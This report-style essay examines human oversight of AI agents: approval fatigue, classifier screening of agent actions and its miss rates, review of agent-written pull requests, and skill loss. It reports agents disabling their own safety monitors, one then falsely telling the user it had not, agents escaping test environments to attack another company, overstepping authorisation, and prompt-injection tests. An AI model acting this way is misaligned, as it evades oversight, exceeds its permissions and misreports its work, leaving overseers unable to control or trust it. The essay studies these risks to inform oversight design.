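Agents make many tool calls, so even a 0.8% rate of irreversible actions can add up. If these actions were spread randomly across calls, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, with a few agents taking them often and many never taking them.

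The figures also don't show whether a person approved those irreversible actions. The 27% of tool calls with no apparent human involvement could include all of the irreversible 0.8%, or none of them. The share of irreversible actions that had human approval, if published, would be a better measure of oversight than the average across all tool calls, most of which carry little risk.

### How approval becomes routine

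Someone working in manual mode may get dozens of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and suggested that many people click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer judges commands. If 97% of the commands were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused three in every hundred at random. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous.

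Anthropic ran that kind of test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier, a model that screens actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Most testers either weren't reading from the start or didn't understand what they read.

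The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own company's systems, so real users may be more careful. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more alert. The rate may differ in ordinary work, though it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

Keeping the human check alongside the classifier would have added very little in this experiment. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) and let the other 110 through.

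Approvals can fail partly because the prompts tell users too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. A command to run a script, for example, can look routine without showing what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling people's files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

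People object far more often when they can understand and judge what they are approving, as they can with a plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of that difference reflects users' preferences rather than closer attention, because they may reject a sensible plan that isn't what they wanted.

Many users turn off permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users and found that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, while only three read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but Anthropic's records show a similar pattern. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) calls this "permission laundering", in which tired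 users give agents much wider access than the work requires.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Anthropic described the doubling of auto-approve use with experience as a steady accumulation of trust, but some of those users may have been tired of approving each action.

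### Models that screen an agent's actions

Companies have responded by handing most approvals to another model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that this was often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users had little or no control over the automated reviewer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to allow the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the project's files without a check, but most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the person's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to allow an action it should block. It also doesn't receive tool results, because a web page or file the agent read could contain an attacker's hidden instructions.

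The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action more carefully in a second pass. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project), and Claude tried to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier is designed to block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

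Users can still set firm limits in advance. Before an action reaches the classifier, Anthropic applies the user's rules about what to forbid and what to ask about. For instance, a user could let Claude work alone on everything except publishing code, and require it to ask before doing that.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 of these actions inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven.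 After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

Cursor has a similar mode, whose classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once.

Screening has quickly become normal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, on every plan. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. For many people, a model now approves actions by default, and the person hears only about the cases it can't resolve.

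### How often screening fails

Both companies have published error rates for their systems.

| Test | Published by | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, 1,053 commands from the tester study | Anthropic | 11% |
| Codex, artificial cases of an overeager agent | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |

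The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each test used different actions. The 17% is the most relevant to everyday work, since those 52 actions came from real sessions. But it amounts to only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more interruptions. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass raised the misses to 17% and reduced the false alarms to 0.4%, or from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions. The choice is defensible because 85 false alarms would probably drive people back to bypassing the approval system, but it lets more dangerous actions through.

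In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, if a user asked Claude to tidy up a pull request, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The researchers had each product's permission checker assess actions that went beyond the user's request, first as normal and then with a statement of what the user had authorised.

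| Product | Unauthorised actions missed | Missed with the statement | Authorised actions blocked | Blocked with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures for misses rest on only 24 unauthorised actions, but the improvement is large in all three products, and both kinds of error fell at once. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. It did in Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. The checkers' errors seem to come more from missing information about what the person wants than from a lack of ability.

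If so, writing a few sentences about scope before a run could prevent more mistakes than approvals during it. But people delegate partly to avoid spelling everything out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also points out that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

The 67% miss rate in that test is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because requests with unclear limits are much harder to judge than ordinary dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, also found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because file edits can bypass the classifier. Neither test shows how often ambiguous requests come up in normal use.

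Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The difference supports the case for screening, but people chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show the rate of harm across all sessions.

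Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an agent will read. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But even without screening, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so nearly all of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

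When auto mode launched, Anthropic conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. By August it argued that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user. These claims can both be true, because the average user in its experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high.

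### What misread permission has cost

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model because of failures its earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of whole runs and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

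In September, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of the October incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then, it was too late to prevent them by interrupting the agent or refusing an approval.

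Two further incidents, both from early October, resemble the consent errors in Anthropic's tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that a user had told one agent not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat. The agent later treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its safety monitor so the result would match an existing example. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard before going ahead without it.

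This is a problem for oversight that relies on an agent's questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same, but these OpenAI agents had apparently identified the relevant issue and still resolved it themselves. For this kind of oversight to work, a model has to recognise a doubtful case and also treat the decision as someone else's.

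One agent removed its monitor and then told the user it hadn't. Anyone who relied on that answer would have believed the monitor was still running, so people who review delegated work need to check the actual changes as well as the agent's account of them.

OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for either case. It says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence in trying to finish the job, and it is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

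These reports are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs without failures. OpenAI reported in September that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to take unauthorised or destructive actions. The total number of incidents could still rise. If the rate per run halves while the number of runs quadruples, incidents double.

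OpenAI now also monitors many of the agents that other companies build with its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that this monitoring runs while the agent works, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Interruptions have the same weakness, because even a person who is watching closely may stop an agent only after it has emailed the wrong customer. Preventing that email requires a rule or a refusal beforehand.

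## Review of finished work and the limit of human attention

A code change or draft report usually does no harm until someone accepts it, so a person can let the agent work alone and check the result at the end. One decision about the finished work can then replace dozens of approvals. This check comes too late for an email to the wrong customer, which does its damage as soon as the agent sends it. The reviewer is also judging work they didn't watch, and agents can produce far more of it than anyone has time to read.

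### One pull request from a cloud agent

Programmers already used pull requests to check finished work, and cloud agents now submit their work the same way. According to Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, GitHub introduced a Copilot agent in May 2025 that takes on a task and returns proposed changes for a person to review.

Suppose a tennis club in Madrid wants its booking site to block cancellations less than 24 hours before a game. The site's maintainer adds the rule to the project's task list and assigns the task to Copilot. As *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains, the agent writes the change and opens the pull request by itself. The new code stays on a separate branch, so members still use the old site.

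The project's tests usually run first. If the change has broken the login page, a test of that page will fail, provided someone has written one. Tests can't catch a mistake they share with the code. If the agent wrongly assumes the club is on London time, every deadline will be an hour late, and any tests the agent wrote on the same assumption will pass.

Next, a second model may read the change and comment on it. It could well flag the time zone, a common source of bugs. It can't check the change against the club's promise that coaches may cancel whenever they like, unless someone has written that promise down where the model can read it. Its one useful comment may also be hard to find among ten about variable names.

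The maintainer may remember the coaches at once, and can also ask whether the rule is a good idea. But this only works if they read the change, and a tidy description and passing tests make it tempting to skip that. If they object, the work can become collaborative again. In an example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a reviewer gives feedback on a Copilot pull request, and the agent changes its code and replies.

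Finally, someone decides to merge the change into the main version of the project. Merging does not itself check the change. The club can reverse the merge and restore the old code in a minute, but it will still have to apologise to any coach whose cancellation the site has refused.

### Acceptance in public projects

Much of the research on agent-written pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset Li and colleagues built from GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents, up to 1 August 2025. Most later studies use a subset of 33,596 from popular projects (those with more than 100 GitHub stars). Codex wrote 65% of that subset and Claude Code only about 1%, so overall averages mostly describe Codex in its first few months.

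The acceptance rate depends on which pull requests a study includes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and found that 61% had been merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covered only bug fixes and left out Codex, found that projects rejected 46%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reported a 68% acceptance rate for Copilot, but it excluded pull requests that no one other than their creator had reviewed or commented on.

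Projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues found this for Claude Code even when they compared its pull requests with human ones from the same developers in the same projects. So the gap isn't only because weaker programmers use agents, but it could still arise because people give agents different work. Trying an idea with an agent takes very little effort, so developers may try ideas they would never have taken the time to code themselves.

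Many rejections also involve no judgment of the code. Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that the most common reasons were that reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they failed a build or test. Hindi and colleagues found that most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. An agent's low acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect how little time maintainers have.

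Data on review time are even harder to interpret. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures the time from when a pull request opens until someone merges or closes it. GitHub's timestamps don't record how long anyone spent reading. If an agent opens a pull request at 5 p.m. on Friday and a maintainer reads it for five minutes on Monday and merges it at 9:05 a.m., the decision time is about 64 hours. A fast decision is just as ambiguous, since it could come from an attentive maintainer or from one who didn't read the change.

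### How often a person comments

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. About 71% of the agent-written ones had some recorded review, slightly more than the human-written ones, but much of that review came from other AI systems.

| Who reviewed, among pull requests with any review | Agent-written | Human-written |
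|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI reviewers | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Only people | 8.1% | 25.2% |

People took part in 42% of the reviews of agent-written code, so about 30% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review. A quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones, so some of what looks like review is a person still directing the agent's work.

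*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) seems to report much more human review. In the average project, people merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests without a human review, compared with 30.5% of those written by people. The two studies can both be right, because this one covers only merged work and gives every project equal weight. If one project merges 1,000 agent pull requests without review, and nine others merge ten each after review, the average review rate across projects is 90%, but people have reviewed only 8% of all the pull requests.

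Even when a person reviews the work, it is often the person who started the agent. In the average project, only about a quarter of agent-written pull requests involve anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that if the agent counts as the author, the person who gave the instruction is an independent second reader. That seems right for errors in the code but is less convincing for errors in the request, because a maintainer who forgot about the coaches when writing the task will probably forget them again when reviewing the result.

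Comments on particular lines are rarer still. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of all 19,450 such comments in AIDev's smaller set, which appeared on 3,177 pull requests, or fewer than one in ten. A maintainer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, so a lack of comments doesn't show whether anyone read it.

### From written code to released software

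If people can't review code as fast as agents write it, much of the extra code should get stuck before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two produced afterwards.

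| Activity after adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents | Multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers using all three kinds of tool produced about seven times as many lines of code per pull request as they would have without the tools. If most of those lines went into pull requests, reviewers would have more pull requests to review and several times as much code in each.

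Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI output could not replace human effort at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the model for a single stage is:

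output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the amount of AI-assisted work that reaches the stage and *H* is the human effort there, each relative to its starting level. With *H* fixed at 1, raising *A* to 2.5 raises output to only 1.23, and an unlimited supply of code would raise output to 1.26. If *H* also rose to 2.5, output would rise to 2.5.

The model's fit to the data doesn't establish that review is the main bottleneck, because Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. The largest drop, from lines to commits, comes before anyone else would normally review the code. Release counts also don't measure how much each release contains. A team that publishes an update every month makes 12 releases a year whether each contains 10 changes or 25.

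App store evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how teams package their work. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. People may not want the extra apps, or may not have found them yet. Either way, much of the additional code had not become software that people used. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where agents might be more useful.

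Teams can also release more software if they spend less time checking it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that developers who use AI release more software but also work longer hours and fix problems after the code goes live. In those cases, some of the review happens after users have encountered the problems.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

The Anthropic employment study examines heavy delegation across a whole company. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, according to PyTorchKR.

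The six-to-one figure counts only sessions that employees started, so it leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them. It adds together the hours of agents working in parallel and excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. Shorter waits may still count as work, as they do in OpenAI's figures for Codex. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues assumed a 40-hour week for people. If employees worked 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8 to one.

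Agents in the study's interactive sessions spent 80% of elapsed time waiting for a person, according to both PyTorchKR and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. In an hour-long session, the agent would work for 12 minutes on average and wait for the other 48. The figure has also circulated in other versions. The summary at the top of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives it as the share of delays that people cause, which is a different quantity.

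Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The waiting time only partly supports this, because an idle agent costs little and a person may have good reasons to leave it idle. Hochstein objects in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Agents also wait when no person is involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026), Blahunka timed a night in which one agent managed others as they built 11 features for a phone app. The model worked for only 26% of the 14.6 hours, and the rest included test runs, builds and idle time.

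### The arithmetic of reading

The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence of a limit. Wilmers and colleagues took the output tokens from employees' interactive sessions, counted each token as 0.75 words and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. At that speed a person gets through 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, in an hour, so:

reading hours = number of agents × output tokens per agent / 20,000

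An employee with one agent that writes 20,000 tokens a day needs an hour to read it all. With four agents that each write 40,000, the employee needs eight hours. Doubling both the number of agents and the amount each one writes quadruples the reading time, because the person's reading speed stays the same.

Hochstein gives the study's weekly reading times for four groups of staff. The other two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming each person could spare ten hours a week to read.

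| Group | Weekly output per person | Time to read it all | Share read in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 240,000 tokens | 12 hours | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 520,000 tokens | 26 hours | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 860,000 tokens | 43 hours | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 8.5 million tokens | 424 hours | 2% |

Reading everything would take half the working week for non-technical employees as a whole, and more than the 168 hours in a full week for engineers.

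Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is intermediate work, such as drafts the agent later replaced, and a reviewer may need only the final version. But even if nine-tenths of engineers' output needed no reading, the rest would take 42 hours a week to read at 250 words a minute. That is a pace for prose, and most people read unfamiliar code more slowly.

Checking a report takes longer than reading it. At 250 words per minute, a 5,000-word market report takes 20 minutes to read. If it contains 40 figures and each takes three minutes to trace to its source, checking them all takes another two hours. A finance team that receives several such reports a day will probably check a few figures and trust the rest.

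So far, Anthropic's code doesn't seem to have become noticeably worse. According to PyTorchKR, the study compared code from agents with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. Teams deleted or reversed both kinds of code at similar rates, and the test covered deletions within 90 days. This careful comparison is reassuring about obvious faults but less informative about subtle ones, because a team can only remove a fault that someone has noticed. People may also have kept the trickiest parts for themselves.

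Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more benefit to the business. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis, because Anthropic published only totals and charts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, because it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing.

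### Managing agents as a job

Employees have responded by spending more effort on the agents themselves. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes writing reusable instructions, planning work for several agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and having one agent review another. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein reports that it was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%.

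An automated classifier produced these figures from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. They are shares of sessions, though Bot Mutiny gives the 22% as a share of employees' time. The two measures may differ a lot, because someone could write instructions for an agent in one short session and spend the rest of the day in meetings.

Some meta-work should reduce the attention needed later. An employee who writes down the club's promise to its coaches won't have to catch that mistake again. Other meta-work exists only because the agents interrupt badly. One engineer at Anthropic complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones, and staff have built an agent to sort other agents' requests. Hochstein connects this to an old finding in safety research that automation gives people different work, not simply less of it.

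The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall rise to the company's growth, but suggests that people are also spending more time on coordination and decisions while agents do the repetitive coding.

The demand for judgment also affects hiring at Anthropic. Hiring managers increasingly look for people who can work independently and judge well, and junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%. The number of technical hires still grew, and the company tripled in size within a year, so this is a change in whom it hires more than a cut in jobs.

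### Sampling and risk-based review

Reviewers who can't check all of an agent's work can check a random sample of it. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 changes contain the same kind of fault. A reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. If only one change contains a fault, the reviewer has a 90% chance of missing it. A manager can therefore use sampling to judge whether an agent is reliable enough for a type of job, but sampling offers little protection against a rare disaster.

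Researchers use sampling in this way. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* examined 306 of 1,497 rejected fixes, enough to estimate how common each reason for rejection was to within five percentage points. A company could measure its agents' error rate with a similar amount of reading, but it still wouldn't know which of the unread items contained errors.

Risk-based review directs attention to the work that could do the most harm. If the 10% of changes that affect payments, passwords or personal data contain 60% of the serious faults, a team that reads only those changes will see most of the serious faults with a tenth of the effort. Automated monitoring of agents' activity can similarly pick out runs that a person should examine.

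Risky work can be hard to recognise. Size is an easy clue, and Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merge larger changes less often, but small changes can be dangerous too. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor was moving a program to a new setup, which sounds like routine work. To flag it as risky, a team would have had to sort the change by what it altered instead of by the task's description. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (April 2026) still listed when automated review needs a human as a question for future research, so there is less evidence for this approach than its common sense might suggest.

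### Summaries and tests

Summaries reduce how much people have to read. If agents condensed their output to a twentieth of its length, the finance team's 43 hours of reading would fall to about two, and the engineers' 424 would fall to 21. People evidently respond to the descriptions agents attach to their work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that found how an agent writes its description is associated with how much reviewers engage and whether they merge the change.

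A persuasive description can also help a bad change get approved. When an agent summarizes its own work, the summary tends to repeat the agent's misunderstandings. Copilot would describe the tennis club's new 24-hour limit clearly but leave out coaches, because it had no information about them. It would be safer for a separate program to build the summary from the actual changes. That summary could at least list every file the agent altered, including any missing from the agent's own account.

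Tests need almost no human attention once they are written, and they catch many problems. Failed builds and tests are among the main reasons projects reject agents' work. Agents can also provide evidence that a person can check quickly. Blahunka's agents had to supply automated tests and a screen recording of each new feature, and a two-minute recording is much easier to judge than 1,000 lines of code.

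Tests are most trustworthy when someone other than the agent decides what they check. The maintainer could write one line saying that a coach can cancel an hour before a game, and the agent's first version would fail. Much office work can't be tested this way. A formula can check that a spreadsheet's columns add up, but no automatic test can establish that a strategy report gives good advice.

### Review by other models

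Review by models has spread fastest, probably because it adds checks without using more of people's time. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He et al. that model review had already overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

The evidence that AI review works as well as human review is weak. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. But a person usually has to decide to merge a change, so work that no person has looked at is less likely to be merged, however good the AI's review was. The abandonment rate was also 13 percentage points higher in the AI-only group, which accounts for more than half of the gap in merge rates.

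The quality of the comments is a more direct test. The study examined 98 pull requests that had only AI reviewers and were closed without merging. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the review was useful. Merged pull requests might have had better comments. Still, a maintainer who has to dismiss seven comments to find three good ones hasn't saved much attention, and may soon stop reading the comments at all.

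A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, only 9% get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 30% still do. Blahunka had a new Claude agent and OpenAI's GPT review each feature at the same time, which should help if models from different companies fail in different ways. Neither model had access to preferences that the developer had never written down.

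In that setup, an agent also approved each plan and merged each feature, so the work had passed every stage of a pull request before a person needed to look at it. The developer still had 11 new features to try out.

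## Whether people who delegate can still judge the work

A person who reviews an agent's work can only catch mistakes they know how to recognise. Most people learn to recognise mistakes by doing similar work themselves, and delegation leaves them less of it to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same worry about people who oversee automated industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

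Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is harder to run. To diagnose the fault, they need to know how the process behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing what happens, and the less they use the knowledge, the harder it is to recall. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

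Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A company can make them write down the readings, but they can do this without noticing what the numbers are. If a computer makes better decisions than its operator, the operator can't check each one and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work.

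### Which conditions AI work meets

The argument holds only if supervision requires skills that people lose when they stop doing the work, failures are too rare to provide practice, and nothing else catches those failures. AI work only partly meets these conditions.

Coding agents still fail often. Developers in SWE-chat pushed back in nearly half of their prompts, so they get plenty of practice at finding faults. Bainbridge allowed for this, noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced. But developers will get less practice as models improve, and the remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot. Tests and other models catch some faults, but not all.

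A reviewer also has more time than a pilot. The maintainer of a booking site can leave a pull request until the next day, look up what they have forgotten and send the work back to the agent. They seldom have to take over by hand, so manual skill matters less than it did in the plants Bainbridge described, but they still have to diagnose the problem.

Diagnosis seems to be a skill that fades. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites aviation research that found automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

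The main field evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. An earlier randomized trial also found that this kind of assistance didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would have come to depend on it.

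### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help keeps programmers from learning an unfamiliar tool. They recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least once a week. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that do several things at once.

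Participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when reviewing an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because they hit more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them.

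The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
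| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. The two people in the last row had also handed over the coding, so people may be able to delegate a task and still learn from it by studying the result.

These groups are weak evidence, however, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able from the start. The averages are also sensitive to individual scores. In a group of four, one person scoring 80% instead of 20% would raise the average by 15 points. The random assignment shows the effect of having access to AI, not the effect of delegating to it.

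### Later trials

Shen and Tamkin predicted that agents would harm learning more than their chat assistant did. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a variant of noughts and crosses for the web. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

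The agent group built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better because they started with better code, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

Careful review seemed to help somewhat. Seven agent users who accepted changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, while six who accepted them automatically got 62%. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on a coding quiz beforehand, and even they understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. Reading an agent's code may therefore give people a weaker understanding of it than writing it themselves, at least if they are students.

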